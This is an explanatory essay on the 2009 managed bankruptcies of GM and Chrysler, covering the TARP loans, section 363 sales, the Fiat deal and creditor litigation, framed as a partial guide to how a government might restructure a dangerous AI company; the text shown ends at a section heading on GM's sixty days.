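# The 2009 GM and Chrysler Managed Bankruptcies, and Whether a Dangerous AI Company Would Be Restructured or Shut Down

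## How GM and Chrysler ran out of money, and what bankruptcy law offered

In the spring and summer of 2009, the United States government put two of the country's three big carmakers, General Motors (GM) and Chrysler, through managed bankruptcies. These took place in court, but the government had largely arranged their financing, timetable and outcome in advance. Both companies survived, but shareholders lost everything, many creditors took heavy losses, GM's chief executive lost his job, and plants and dealerships closed. Taxpayers ended up owning about 61 percent of GM and 10 percent of Chrysler, according to *The Use of TARP Funds in the Support and Reorganization* (2009), a report by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had created to oversee the rescue money.

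The GM and Chrysler bankruptcies are an imperfect guide to what a government could do if an AI company's systems caused, or credibly threatened, grave harm. It could force a restructuring, changing the company's owners, leaders, structure or business while it kept operating, or it could order the company to shut down. What a government would probably do is a separate question from what it should do. The carmakers were short of money, while a dangerous AI company might be rich. How much that difference matters depends on where the government got its power over GM and Chrysler.

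### A long decline and a sudden stop

GM lost nearly $40 billion in 2007 and $31 billion in 2008. Ford lost about $18 billion over the same two years, most of it in 2008. Chrysler was privately held and published no earnings, but it was losing money on a comparable scale. Goolsbee and Krueger (2015), in *A Retrospective Look at Rescuing and Restructuring General Motors and Chrysler*, rank these results among the worst in American corporate history. Both economists took part in the Obama administration's deliberations, so their account is well informed but not impartial.

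The financial crisis caused only part of the companies' trouble, though their executives blamed it. The three firms' combined share of the American market had fallen from 71 percent in 1998 to 47 percent in 2008, even though by the end they were selling cars for $2,000 to $3,000 less than comparable rival models. Buyers doubted the cars' quality and resale value, and the firms had few fuel-efficient models to offer when fuel prices rose. Meanwhile, foreign companies such as Toyota and Honda were expanding their American factories, mostly with non-union labor.

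High fixed costs, which a company pays however few cars it makes, turned falling sales into enormous losses. With retirees' pensions and health care included, the three firms' average labor costs were almost 45 percent higher than those of the foreign-owned plants. Contracts with the United Auto Workers (UAW) also entitled laid-off workers to 95 percent of their pay, so stopping a production line saved much less than an outsider might expect.

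Then sales collapsed. Americans bought 17.3 million cars and light trucks in 2000, 13.2 million in 2008 and fewer than 10 million in 2009. About 90 percent of buyers borrow to pay for a car, many of them from the carmakers' own finance companies, which raised their money in credit markets that had now seized up. GM's lender, GMAC, virtually stopped lending except to people with the best credit scores, according to *U.S. Motor Vehicle Industry*, a study for the Congressional Research Service (Canis, Bickley and colleagues, 2009). The study also reports that Chrysler's cash shrank from $9.4 billion in mid-2008 to an estimated $2.5 billion at the end of the year, when it faced $11.6 billion of spending over the next three months, and that GM told Congress in December it needed $4 billion immediately to stay solvent until January.

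Ford had most of the same troubles but avoided bankruptcy largely through timing. In 2006, when observers thought it was the most likely of the three to fail, it raised $23.5 billion by pledging nearly everything it owned. It began restructuring and sold Jaguar, Land Rover and Aston Martin. When credit became scarce two years later, Ford already had its money. It still argued for helping its competitors, because 80 percent of its supplier network overlapped with theirs and their collapse could have stopped its own assembly lines. Nye (2020), in *Automotive Bridge Loans*, records that the Ford family feared a rescue would dilute its stake, but that the company still used some public support, later borrowing about $5.9 billion from an Energy Department program for advanced vehicles and using a Federal Reserve lending facility.

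### From a refusal in Congress to loans from a bank fund

In November 2008 the three chief executives asked Congress for an unconditional $25 billion "bridge loan", short-term money to carry their companies through the crisis. Congressional leaders told them to come back with plans. They returned on December 2 with requests totaling $34 billion. On December 10 the House voted 237 to 170 to lend GM and Chrysler $14 billion. In the Senate, talks over concessions from the union and the bondholders broke down, and on December 11 a motion to end debate failed because it received 52 votes, with 35 against, and needed 60. The Federal Reserve offered no alternative, because its chairman doubted that the companies had adequate collateral.

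The only remaining source of money was the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion fund that Congress had created in October for the financial crisis. Congress had authorized the Treasury to buy troubled assets "from any financial institution". Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told a House committee on November 18 that he did not regard saving carmakers as the fund's purpose. On December 19, President George W. Bush announced that the loans would come from TARP.

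The legal case depended on the statute's definition of a financial institution, which covered "any institution, including, but not limited to, any bank" and several similar businesses, provided that American law established and regulated it and that it had significant operations in the country. Government lawyers reasoned that GM was an institution, was regulated by American law and operated in America. On that reading a bakery chain would also qualify and the word "financial" would have no effect, so the Congressional Oversight Panel found it hard to reconcile with the usual rules for interpreting statutes. Before the appeals court in the Chrysler case, the government offered a narrower theory that Chrysler's lending arm was plainly a financial institution and could not survive without Chrysler. This argument is better because it at least explains why a carmaker might qualify when a bakery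 would not.

Evidence of what Congress had wanted was mixed. Lawmakers had debated TARP as a bill for banks, and their later attempt to pass a separate law for carmakers suggests that many of them thought one was needed. Yet four Democratic leaders had written to Bush on December 4 asking him to use TARP, and in July 2009 the Senate rejected a proposal to limit the carmakers' access to it. No court settled the matter. Judges in the two bankruptcies held that the objectors lacked standing to raise it or that it was moot, and the panel thought it might never be resolved.

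The administration judged a collapse intolerable and found authority to act in a law written for banks, one month after its own Treasury secretary had said it had no such authority. No challenger managed to stop it. This is telling evidence of what governments do, but it does not settle the harder question of whether a government should act on so thin a legal basis.

The December loans came to $17.4 billion, of which GM's share was $13.4 billion and Chrysler's $4 billion. Interest ran at 5 percent, or at three points above a standard interbank rate if that was higher. The White House's *Financing Assistance to Facilitate the Restructuring of Auto Manufacturers* (2008) lists the conditions. Some were binding:

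- limits on executive pay, and no corporate jets;
- no new dividends while the companies owed the government money;
- open books, and a government veto over any transaction above $100 million.

Other terms were targets that the companies could depart from if they justified it. They were to swap two-thirds of their unsecured debt for shares, and to bring wages and work rules into line with those at the foreign-owned plants. They were also to pay in stock half of what they owed the VEBA, the union-linked trust for retired workers' health costs.

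Each company had to submit a plan by February 17, 2009 showing how it would become "viable", which meant having a positive net present value after counting all future costs, and being able to repay the loan. If it had not succeeded by March 31, the Treasury would demand repayment. Neither company could have repaid, so the real threat was bankruptcy. The Treasury had prepared for that too. Nye points out a clause that gave it the exclusive right to convert its loans into bankruptcy financing if either company filed.

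In a speech published as *President Bush Discusses Administration's Plan to Assist Automakers* (White House, 2008), Bush argued against sending GM and Chrysler straight to bankruptcy court because customers would worry about warranties and spare parts, and because the companies had made none of the legal and financial preparations for an orderly case. The loans would give the companies three months to restructure out of court or prepare for bankruptcy. Polls partly supported his concern about customers. In one, 80 percent of respondents said that concerns about warranties and parts would make them unlikely to buy from a carmaker in bankruptcy, but Canis and colleagues note that two later polls found much less reluctance if the government backed the process.

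### Bankruptcy law, with a small example

Alder Cycles, a hypothetical bicycle maker, has run out of cash. It owes $10 million to a bank, which can claim the factory and machines as collateral if Alder does not pay. Alder also owes $1 million in wages and taxes, and $8 million to suppliers and bondholders who have no collateral.

Liquidation means closing Alder and selling its assets to pay its creditors, usually under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code. A court-supervised trustee sells the factory and machines for $6 million and everything else, such as unsold bicycles and the brand name, for $2.2 million. The bank is paid first, but only up to the value of its collateral, so it gets $6 million and the $4 million it is still owed becomes an ordinary unsecured claim. The workers and the tax office then receive their $1 million. That leaves $1.2 million for $12 million of unsecured claims, or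 10 cents on the dollar. Shareholders get nothing because they are paid only after all the creditors have been paid in full.

The rule about collateral mattered in 2009. Conaway, a bankruptcy lawyer, reports in *GM and Chrysler* (2009) that GM had about $50 billion of secured debt, while the court estimated that its assets would bring $6 billion to $10 billion in a liquidation.

Liquidation also destroys value, because a working factory with trained staff and loyal dealers is worth more than its machines at auction. Chapter 11 exists to preserve that difference. Under it Alder keeps operating, normally under its own managers, while the law bars creditors from collecting. It can cancel burdensome contracts cheaply: if it walks out of a warehouse lease, the landlord's damages become one more unsecured claim, worth cents on the dollar. For the carmakers this mattered most with dealers, whose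 franchises they would otherwise have had to end under the laws of nearly every state. (Canceling a union contract is harder, and takes a finding by the court.)

Alder then proposes a plan for its debts, and creditors vote on it in classes. A class accepts if a majority of its creditors, holding at least two-thirds of the money owed to the class, vote yes. Each creditor who votes no must still get at least what liquidation would have paid. If a class rejects the plan, nobody ranking below it may receive anything until that class has been paid in full. This is called the absolute priority rule. The bargaining can take years.

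But Alder has to pay wages on Friday. It needs a debtor-in-possession (DIP) loan, which is a new loan to a company in bankruptcy. The company usually repays this loan before its older debts, because otherwise few people would lend to a bankrupt firm. Suppose a lender advances $2 million and takes the unsold bicycles and the brand name as collateral.

Alder can avoid a long fight over a reorganization plan by using a section 363 sale, in which a court approves the sale of a bankrupt company's assets without a creditor vote on a full plan. A new company, New Alder, offers $13 million for the working business, including $8 million for the factory and machines. Creditors may object, but the judge decides. New Alder takes the business "free and clear", without the debts and legal claims attached to the old company. The bank's claim on the factory becomes a claim on the sale money. A rider injured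 by an old Alder frame may have to seek compensation from the bankrupt old company, which has little left to pay with.

| Claimant | Owed ($m) | Paid in a liquidation ($m) | Paid after a section 363 sale ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 10.0 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| DIP lender | 2.0 | no loan made | 2.0 |
| Wages and taxes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Suppliers and bondholders | 8.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Shareholders | – | 0 | 0 |
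| Total | | 8.2 | 13.0 |

In GM's bankruptcy, New GM bought the working business, while Old GM, the bankrupt shell, kept most of the liabilities.

The buyer may also pay some of the old company's creditors and not others. New Alder needs gears, so it might pay the gear supplier's old bills in full while the paint supplier gets 20 cents on the dollar from the shell. This doesn't violate the legal order in which creditors are paid, because the gear supplier's money comes from the buyer and not from the bankrupt estate. But courts watch for sales that are really reorganization plans, arranged as sales so that creditors don't get to vote. The law professors Mark Roe and David Skeel questioned the Chrysler sale on this ground, but the courts found that it was not such a plan.

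### Why the last lender sets the terms

No one has to make a DIP loan. If Alder's lender walks away, the business closes, and the old creditors share $8.2 million instead of the $11 million they would get after the sale and repayment of the loan. The creditors therefore have reason to accept almost any conditions that cost them less than the $2.8 million difference. The lender can ask for a new chief executive, a cheaper union contract or a sale within six weeks. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, practitioners call this the Golden Rule: "Those with the gold make the rules." The bankruptcy code doesn't limit such conditions, but the court must hear objections and approve the loan.

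Competition normally limits the terms a lender can demand, because a company that dislikes one offer can look for another. In early 2009, GM and Chrysler needed tens of billions of dollars and credit markets had frozen, so they had no other offer to turn to. A lender that also intends to buy the business has even more power, since it can decide which contracts, dealers and suppliers the new company will keep. The government became both lender and buyer at GM. Its power over the company came more from GM's need for cash than from any authority to give it orders, and a company with plenty of money could have refused the loan and its terms.

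### The choices in early 2009

Barack Obama took office in January, and his administration soon rejected the viability plans that both companies filed on February 17. It had roughly four options.

The government could do nothing, but both companies would then have run out of money and most likely been liquidated. The Bush White House had estimated that this would immediately eliminate about 1.1 million jobs and reduce economic growth by more than one percentage point. The Congressional Oversight Panel later explained in *An Update on TARP Support for the Domestic Automotive Industry* (2011) that this estimate covered only about six months. Competitors would probably have reopened many of the idle plants in time, but neither the Bush nor the Obama administration was willing to wait for that in the middle of a deep recession.

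Unconditional loans, which the executives had asked for in November, would have kept the plants open for a while but left the labor costs and debts unchanged. They would also have been a bet that sales would return to 17 million a year, a level that easy credit had helped to inflate. Goolsbee and Krueger feared a repeat of Japan's experience, in which the government propped up failing firms for years. Unconditional loans also create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others are expected to bear the losses.

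The third possibility was to wait for private lenders or a foreign buyer. Goolsbee and Krueger dismiss this as unrealistic, arguing that private financing was unavailable and that antitrust and national-security reviews of a foreign purchase would have taken months that the companies did not have. The panel was less certain and said investors might eventually have bought some of the better parts of the companies. Critics of the rescue still dispute the point.

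That left a managed bankruptcy, which the companies had resisted from the start. In its February plan, GM estimated that its out-of-court proposal would cost the public $27 billion. It estimated that a bankruptcy all its bondholders had agreed to beforehand would cost $36 billion, a contested one $46 billion to $55 billion, and a traditional case of 18 to 24 months as much as $86 billion. It added that since 1995 only 3 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in assets had completed a reorganization within 90 days. GM's managers had reason to make bankruptcy look expensive, and Douglas Foley, a bankruptcy lawyer whom the Congressional Research Service consulted, thought that the companies' plans overstated its costs and understated its benefits. GM's three bankruptcy scenarios also left out a quick section 363 sale to a buyer that the government had created and financed.

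## Chrysler: saving a company its rescuers expected to fail

In March 2009 Larry Summers, the director of the National Economic Council, held a straw vote among the White House's economic and auto advisers on whether Chrysler would survive for five years if the government supported a merger with the Italian carmaker Fiat. A narrow majority, including Goolsbee and Krueger, voted no, but Obama decided to save the company.

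Summers and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner led the Auto Task Force, which designed both restructurings. It had a working team at the Treasury under Steven Rattner, who had co-founded a private equity firm, and Ron Bloom, a former investment banker who had advised the president of the steelworkers' union. The advisers agreed that the government had to save GM but disagreed about Chrysler, which was smaller and weaker.

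### The case for letting Chrysler go

The economists doubted that there would be enough buyers for both companies. They expected American sales to settle at 15 to 15.5 million vehicles a year after the recession, and thought that GM and Chrysler could both be viable only in a market of more than 16 million. Keeping all three Detroit companies open in a smaller market might endanger them all.

They also expected Chrysler's customers to switch to GM and Ford. About three-quarters of the vehicles Chrysler sold in 2008 were pickups, minivans and other large or sporty models, compared with 39 percent of the whole market. Among Chrysler's competitors, GM and Ford sold two-thirds of the vehicles of those types and 87 percent of the full-size pickups. Someone who could no longer buy a Dodge Ram would probably buy another pickup built in America, so other plants would replace many of the jobs lost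 at Chrysler. The argument was weaker for minivans, because GM and Ford sold few of them, but Toyota and Honda made theirs in American factories.

These extra sales would make GM more profitable and its rescue cheaper. Saving Chrysler would have the opposite effect, leaving taxpayers to support two companies competing for the same buyers.

Chrysler's history was discouraging too. Daimler-Benz had merged with it in 1998, failed to make the combination work in a much better economy, and given up in 2007. The private equity firm Cerberus then bought the company and did no better. Roe and Chung (2012) note in *How the Chrysler Reorganization Differed from Prior Practice* that the government had already backed a billion-dollar rescue in 1979 and 1980, and that *Consumer Reports* rated Chrysler's cars the least reliable of any large carmaker's in the United States. Goolsbee and Krueger saw little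 reason to think Fiat would reassure American buyers, and even with Fiat, Chrysler would be small in an industry that rewards size.

The remaining reason to save Chrysler was jobs. The advisers estimated that a messy liquidation would eliminate about 300,000 of them if no other carmaker in America picked up Chrysler's sales. That would have been a terrible loss, but the country was then losing about 700,000 jobs a month. Carmaking also needs a lot of capital for each worker, so the same public money could probably have saved more jobs in another industry.

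### Why Obama saved it

The economists accepted that other companies would eventually buy Jeep and the minivan business, and that competitors would expand to replace Chrysler's output. But this could take years, and in the meantime Chrysler's failure might bankrupt parts makers that GM and Ford also relied on. A collapse would also cost the government money, because it would have to pay for unemployment benefits and pension guarantees.

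Some of these fears rested on poor evidence. Many estimates of job losses and damage to suppliers came from industry representatives, who had reason to exaggerate. Goolsbee and Krueger pointed out to their colleagues that about half of the workers in the supply chain made replacement parts, which drivers would still need if Chrysler closed.

Rattner later wrote that "the case for saving Chrysler was based more on political and social reality." According to *The Rescue of the US Auto Industry, Module C*, Yale New Bagehot's case study of the Chrysler bankruptcy, the losses would have fallen on the industrial Midwest, including districts where unemployment had already reached 24 percent. The team also discussed having GM take over Chrysler's best brands, which would have cost taxpayers less but saved fewer American jobs.

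Roe and Chung raise two less flattering possibilities. The administration may have been rewarding a group that had helped it win states such as Ohio and Indiana, or it may have hoped that rescuing blue-collar employers would make its unpopular bank rescues easier to defend. They leave both open. Polls presented at Obama's meetings showed large majorities against bailing out any company, including carmakers, so he was not simply following public opinion, and any political reward would have had to come from the towns and unions with the most to lose.

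Chrysler's case shows more than GM's about what a government does when it could let a large company close. Obama's advisers feared that GM's failure would bring down the whole industry, which left them little choice. Obama chose to restructure Chrysler even though his advisers thought the country could survive its failure, most of them expected it to fail anyway, and his own economists had made the case for letting it fail.

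Whether he should have saved Chrysler is harder to say. The company survived, but Goolsbee and Krueger attribute this mainly to a rebound in car sales that few people had predicted. Chrysler's market share rose by 3.5 percentage points between 2009 and the first half of 2014. If total sales had stayed at their 2009 level, Chrysler would have needed a gain of 12.4 points to sell as many vehicles as it did. GM's share kept falling, which gives some support to the worry that saving Chrysler would hurt GM. So the advisers who voted no had a reasonable argument but were unlucky in their forecast.

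### The deal with Fiat

On March 30 the administration rejected Chrysler's February plan and announced that the company could not survive alone. The Congressional Oversight Panel lists the weaknesses the auto team had found, including poor quality, inflexible factories and too much dependence on one region. The administration gave Chrysler 30 days to reach an agreement with Fiat and win concessions from its lenders and workers. If Chrysler succeeded, the government would consider investing up to $6 billion, but otherwise it would provide no more money.

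Fiat was the only potential partner left. Chrysler had been looking for one since 2007, when it approached Nissan-Renault, and had talked with GM in the second half of 2008. It tried both again in early 2009, and both refused.

Treasury officials mediated between Fiat and Chrysler and sometimes led the negotiations themselves. Fiat would pay no cash. It would contribute small-car technology, foreign distribution and management in exchange for 20 percent of a new company. It could earn another 15 percent in three equal steps:

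- getting approval to build one of its engines in the United States;
- reaching $1.5 billion in sales outside North America and signing up most of Fiat's Latin American dealers;
- developing a car that could travel 40 miles on a gallon of gasoline, for assembly in an American plant.

Fiat could not take a majority stake in Chrysler until Chrysler had repaid its government loans. In effect, the Treasury was giving Fiat shares in exchange for its work as a partner and for help with some of the Treasury's own goals on fuel economy and American production.

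The other parties also made concessions. The UAW accepted more low-paid new hires and agreed to binding arbitration in its next contract talks, which amounted to a promise not to strike. Cerberus and Daimler gave up their shares and forgave a $2 billion loan. Cerberus also gave up its ownership of Chrysler's headquarters, and Daimler agreed to put $600 million into the pension funds.

The secured lenders were the last obstacle. Chrysler owed them $6.9 billion, backed by most of its assets, and the Treasury offered $2 billion in cash, or 29 cents on the dollar. On April 28 lenders holding 70 percent of the debt accepted, but the rest did not agree by the April 30 deadline. If they had, Chrysler might have avoided bankruptcy, an outcome the auto team had thought so unlikely that it had not studied the numbers. Some holdouts may have expected to do better if Chrysler failed. Yale New Bagehot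 cites the law professor Henry Hu, who suggested that some could have bought insurance against a Chrysler default, or securities in Ford and GM that would gain from Chrysler's bankruptcy.

Chrysler filed for bankruptcy that day. The Treasury said the company had met the conditions for viability, although the agreements did not fully match the terms announced on March 30. It blamed the bankruptcy on investment firms and hedge funds that had refused "reasonable offers". The government had carried out its threat against the holdouts but had been flexible about its threat to abandon Chrysler.

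### From the filing to the sale

A conventional Chapter 11 case would have been slow, and Rattner estimated that each extra month of keeping Chrysler in business would cost the Treasury $500 million to $1 billion, which it would never recover if the company was then liquidated. The team also wanted to try a quick section 363 sale with Chrysler before attempting one with the much larger GM.

The American and Canadian governments first provided a DIP loan so that Chrysler could pay its bills. They committed $4.1 billion and later raised this to almost $5 billion. Chrysler used less than $3 billion, of which the Treasury lent $1.89 billion. The loan's terms required Chrysler to ask by May 4 for approval of the sale. The sale agreement allowed Fiat to withdraw if the deal had not closed by June 15.

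Fiat set up a company, New Chrysler, to buy the working business. The Treasury lent New Chrysler $6.64 billion in new money. New Chrysler paid $2 billion of this to the bankrupt shell, Old Chrysler, which passed it on to the secured lenders. New Chrysler kept the rest to run the business. It also took over $500 million of the Treasury's January loan to Chrysler and many of the old company's other debts, including warranties and bills from suppliers.

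| Claimant | Owed | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Secured lenders | $6.9 billion | $2 billion in cash |
| VEBA | $8 billion to $10.6 billion (sources differ) | A $4.6 billion note and 55 percent of the shares |
| US Treasury, for its January 2009 loan | $4 billion | $1.9 billion in 2010, and $0.5 billion carried over to New Chrysler |
| Cerberus and Daimler, for their loan | $2 billion | Nothing |
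| Unsecured creditors left with Old Chrysler | – | Nothing |

People with product-liability claims against Old Chrysler could not collect from New Chrysler, as Bloom told the Congressional Oversight Panel in July 2009. Chrysler also used the bankruptcy to drop 789 of its nearly 3,200 dealers, who employed more than 40,000 people. By August it was planning to open new dealerships, often near the ones it had closed. Some critics concluded that it had used the bankruptcy to remove dealers it already wanted to drop.

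Sources give different lengths for the bankruptcy. The judge approved the sale 31 days after the filing, on May 31, so the 31-day figure presumably runs to his decision. Appeals delayed the closing until June 10, the 42nd day counting both the filing and closing dates. Neither number covers the whole case, since the court was still dealing with what remained of Old Chrysler in 2016.

The ownership figures look inconsistent for a similar reason. At the closing, the VEBA held 67.69 percent of New Chrysler, Fiat 20 percent, the US Treasury 9.85 percent and the Canadian governments 2.46 percent. The VEBA's stake is usually given as 55 percent, which is what it would hold after Fiat earned its extra 15 percent and diluted the other owners. The Treasury would then hold 8 percent.

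A majority of the shares did not give the union control. The VEBA's independent trustees could choose only one of the nine directors, while the Treasury chose the first four, Fiat three and Canada one. Fiat's chief executive, Sergio Marchionne, replaced Robert Nardelli as head of Chrysler. The Treasury also limited the trust's gains by claiming any proceeds from the VEBA's shares above $4.25 billion, a threshold that would grow by 9 percent a year.

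### Who paid for the favored creditors?

The secured lenders got 29 cents on the dollar, while the VEBA, whose claim was unsecured, received the shares and a note with a face value of roughly half what Chrysler owed it. The note was worth less than its face value because many people expected Chrysler to fail, but the shares proved valuable. In January 2014 Fiat bought the VEBA's remaining stake for $3.65 billion.

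This comparison alone does not show that anyone broke the rules. If the lenders' collateral was worth only $2 billion and nothing else was left for creditors, the lenders received everything they were entitled to. Whatever the VEBA got was then a gift from the government, which, like the buyer in the bicycle example, could choose whom to pay.

But suppose, as Roe and Chung do in one example, that the assets would have brought $5 billion in a liquidation. New Chrysler would then have underpaid by $3 billion, and that money would have helped it pay the creditors it chose to pay. The example is not absurd, because Chrysler had a new body-stamping plant that had cost $1 billion, and people were valuing the Jeep brand at about $2 billion. The company's experts, however, told the court that a liquidation would bring between nothing and $1.2 billion. Roe and Chung claim no expertise in valuing car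 companies and don't say which figure was right.

An open auction could have helped answer the question. But under the court-approved rules, a bid qualified only if the bidder also took on the debts selected in the government's plan, which Roe and Chung put at more than $17 billion. Anyone who wanted only the factories and brands had to submit a non-qualified bid, and Chrysler would have to consult the government and the union about it. No rival bid arrived, perhaps because nobody would pay more than $2 billion for the assets, or perhaps because nobody thought such a bid had a chance.

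In 2010, Roe and Skeel charged that the deal was a reorganization plan disguised as a sale. Their argument depends on the history of section 363. Congress wrote the section with limited sales in mind, and the standard example is a bankrupt grocer who needs permission to sell fruit before it rots. Judges were at first hostile to sales of whole companies because the section gave them no way to check that creditors were paid in the right order. They came to accept such sales in the 1990s, usually on the understanding that the buyer would pay cash after a fair auction and the court would then distribute the cash under the normal rules.

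The Chrysler sale largely determined in advance what creditors would receive, because it decided which of them would move to the healthy company and which would stay with the shell. Roe and Skeel thought the court should therefore have required the protections of a full plan, including disclosure and a creditor vote. They called the result a "tour de force", though not entirely as praise.

### Was it an ordinary bankruptcy?

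The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) concluded that the Treasury had "negotiated aggressively with all the players" and thought the government had acted much like any other DIP lender. The panel asked two law professors for an analysis. One, Stephen Lubben, testified that the basic structure of both car bankruptcies was "entirely ordinary" and wrote that the Chrysler sale was well within the practice of the previous decade. The other, Barry Adler, was among the scholars who criticized the court for not checking whether the lenders had received enough.

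Roe and Chung tested the claim that Chrysler's sale was ordinary. From a database of large bankruptcies, they collected 63 earlier section 363 sales with complete figures and measured how much old debt each buyer had taken on. A buyer who pays only cash cannot favor one old creditor over another, but the more old debt a buyer takes on, the more room there is to do so.

| Measure | Median of 63 earlier sales | Chrysler |
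|---|---|---|
| Cash as a share of the price | 94% | 10% |
| Debts taken on as a share of the price | 2% | 90% |
| Share of the company's old debts that the buyer took on | 0% | 48% |

They also considered whether courts had been quietly protecting workers' pensions in other cases, which would have made Chrysler look less unusual, but found no such pattern. When Bethlehem Steel was sold in 2003, for example, the buyer took on $35 million of its $7.1 billion in pension liabilities, whereas Chrysler's buyer took on $8.1 billion out of $13.5 billion.

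Given these figures, it is hard to call the sale financially ordinary. A few earlier buyers had taken on debt on a similar scale, most notably in the sale of Trans World Airlines, but that case was controversial too. In most of the other cases, the debts were secured by assets that the business needed, or the court had overseen a strong auction. Roe and Chung argue that an unusual sale creates an opportunity to cheat creditors, but they do not claim it proves that anyone did.

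Lubben's point can still hold in a narrower form. The legal steps were familiar, and DIP lenders often do demand a fast sale. But the government was an odd DIP lender, because neither it nor Chrysler expected the company to repay the loan. The Treasury recovered about $160 million of the $1.89 billion it lent. It used its power as a lender to keep Chrysler open and to decide which creditors would be part of the company's future, whereas a commercial lender would have used that power mainly to get its money back.

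Some of those decisions had a business reason. New Chrysler needed workers and parts, and courts sometimes let a bankrupt company pay an essential supplier's old bills so that deliveries continue. The Treasury made a similar argument about the union, whose members might reject a new contract if the company abandoned their health fund. The courts accepted that the VEBA received its shares in return for the union's new concessions, not as payment of an old debt. This reasonably explains why the union got something, but doesn't show that it had to get so much.

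The lenders' consent is another strong argument for the deal. By the time the court ruled, holders of 92.5 percent of the secured debt had supported the sale, and their loan agreement let the majority bind the rest. However, several of the largest lenders were relying on TARP money. Citigroup had received $45 billion and JPMorgan $25 billion. The White House forbade the auto team to use this as leverage, but Gary Peters, a Michigan congressman, mentioned the banks' TARP loans when he asked their chief executives to forgive Chrysler's debt. In a full reorganization, the court might have made these banks vote separately from the other lenders, whose objections would then have counted for much more.

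The lenders probably received at least as much as they would have in a liquidation in the spring of 2009. Chrysler had failed for two years to find another partner, credit was scarce, and most of the lenders accepted the money. But the sale's designers had removed the auction and the vote that might have confirmed this, so the holdouts had some reason to distrust the price.

### The Indiana funds go to court

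Three Indiana state funds (for retired teachers, the state police, and construction projects) led the legal challenge. They held only $42 million of the $6.9 billion in secured debt, so at 29 cents on the dollar they would get about $12 million. They argued that the sale reversed the legal order of payment and undervalued the collateral, and that a slower sale or even a liquidation might bring more. They and other dissenting lenders also complained that the bidding rules were meant to keep competitors away.

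The bankruptcy judge rejected these arguments on May 31. He noted that the funds had produced no valuation of their own to counter the company's, and found that the majority's consent bound them. He wrote that the government's role as the source of the money did not change the legal analysis. The only alternative to the Fiat deal was immediate liquidation, and any serious delay would damage the business.

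The judge was probably right about the danger of delay, but the government had helped to create that danger. Its loan depended on a quick sale, and the sale agreement let Fiat withdraw after a set date. A judge who wanted more time to test the price risked losing both the lender and the buyer. Chrysler really was losing money, so the deadline was more than a bargaining tactic, but it left the court very little room to ask for changes.

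The appeals took ten days. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, paused the sale on June 2, heard the case on June 5 and upheld the judge's decision almost immediately. On June 8 Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg put the sale on hold again while the Supreme Court considered whether to intervene. The next day the Court refused to extend the delay. It held that the funds had not met the requirements, which include a reasonable chance that four justices would agree to take the case and a fair prospect of winning it. The Court did not rule on whether the sale was lawful. The deal closed on June 10.

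In September the funds asked the Supreme Court to decide whether section 363 could serve as a "side door" around the protections of a normal reorganization. By then Fiat was running New Chrysler and the lenders' money had been paid out. On December 14, 2009, the Court vacated the Second Circuit's judgment and disposed of the appeal as moot, meaning there was no live dispute left to settle. The funds did not get their collateral back, but the ruling in the government's favor lost its force as a precedent, so other courts could still approve a sale like Chrysler's without being obliged to by the Second Circuit's opinion. Some legal scholars think the justices wanted this result.

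## General Motors: two rejected plans and forty days in court

General Motors filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009, the day after a judge approved Chrysler's sale. Six months earlier, GM's managers had told Congress that bankruptcy was far too risky for a carmaker. They wrote two plans to avoid it, but Congress did not fund the first and the Treasury rejected the second.

### Why GM called bankruptcy unthinkable

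General Motors' *Restructuring Plan for Long-Term Viability* (2008), sent to Congress on December 2, asked for a $12 billion loan and a $6 billion credit line to use if car sales fell further than the company expected. GM offered to drop brands and dealers, focus its new models on more fuel-efficient cars, and cut its labor costs to the level of the foreign-owned plants by 2012. It admitted mistakes, including union contracts it could no longer afford and too little investment in small cars, but maintained that only the economic collapse had forced it to ask for help.

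GM gave several reasons for ruling out bankruptcy. So many parties had claims on the company that the case might drag on, the administrative costs would be high, and GM might be unable to borrow money in the meantime. Above all, it feared losing customers, because car buyers, unlike airline passengers, would need the company for years after they had paid.

Some evidence supported this fear. Market researchers had surveyed people who considered a GM vehicle but bought a competitor's, and more than 30 percent gave a possible GM bankruptcy as their main reason. GM concluded that a federal loan would reassure buyers. But rumors of bankruptcy were already driving buyers away, and a loan that ran out in March would keep the rumors going.

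Fritz Henderson, then GM's president, repeated the argument on morning television the next day, according to The Washington Times (2008). Less than seven months later, as chief executive, he testified in bankruptcy court that GM would have to liquidate unless the Treasury kept lending to it during the bankruptcy.

### Why the Treasury rejected the February plan

By February 17, when GM submitted its second plan, it had cut its forecast of American car sales in 2009 from 12 million to 10.5 million. General Motors' *2009 — 2014 Restructuring Plan* (2009) asked for up to $30 billion in total, including the $13.4 billion that the Bush administration had already promised. GM now planned to have 33 American plants in 2012 instead of 38, and to match its competitors' labor costs in 2009 instead of 2012.

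The loan agreement's test of viability was a positive net present value, and GM calculated that its own would be $5 billion to $14 billion. The calculation assumed that bondholders and the VEBA would accept the debt-for-share swaps the agreement called for, but neither had done so.

The Treasury gave its answer on March 30. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Determination of Viability Summary* (2009), officials noted that GM had missed three conditions of its loan: union members had not approved the labor changes, the VEBA terms were unsettled, and the bond exchange had not begun. They also thought GM's forecasts were too hopeful:

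- GM's share of the American market had fallen from 45 percent in 1980 to 22 percent in 2008. GM expected the decline to continue at less than half its historical rate, even though it was about to drop brands that accounted for 1.8 percentage points of its share.
- It expected its profit margins to hold steady while it sold more small cars, which earned less than trucks.
- Payments for retirees and other old obligations would reach about $6 billion a year by 2013. GM would have to sell 900,000 extra cars a year to cover them.

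Even if all GM's forecasts came true, it would spend $14.5 billion more over six years than it took in. The officials judged viability mainly by whether the company could generate cash and earn an adequate return over a normal business cycle, a harder test than the loan agreement set. GM could fairly have complained, but later events supported the officials' doubts. As Goolsbee and Krueger point out, GM had forecast a 2012 market of 16 million vehicles and a 20 percent share for itself. The actual figures were 14.4 million and 17.6 percent, so GM sold about a fifth fewer vehicles than it had forecast.

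The Treasury still believed there could be a viable business inside GM, so it gave the company 60 more days of funding to produce a tougher plan, twice as long as Chrysler got.

### Sixty days in Detroit

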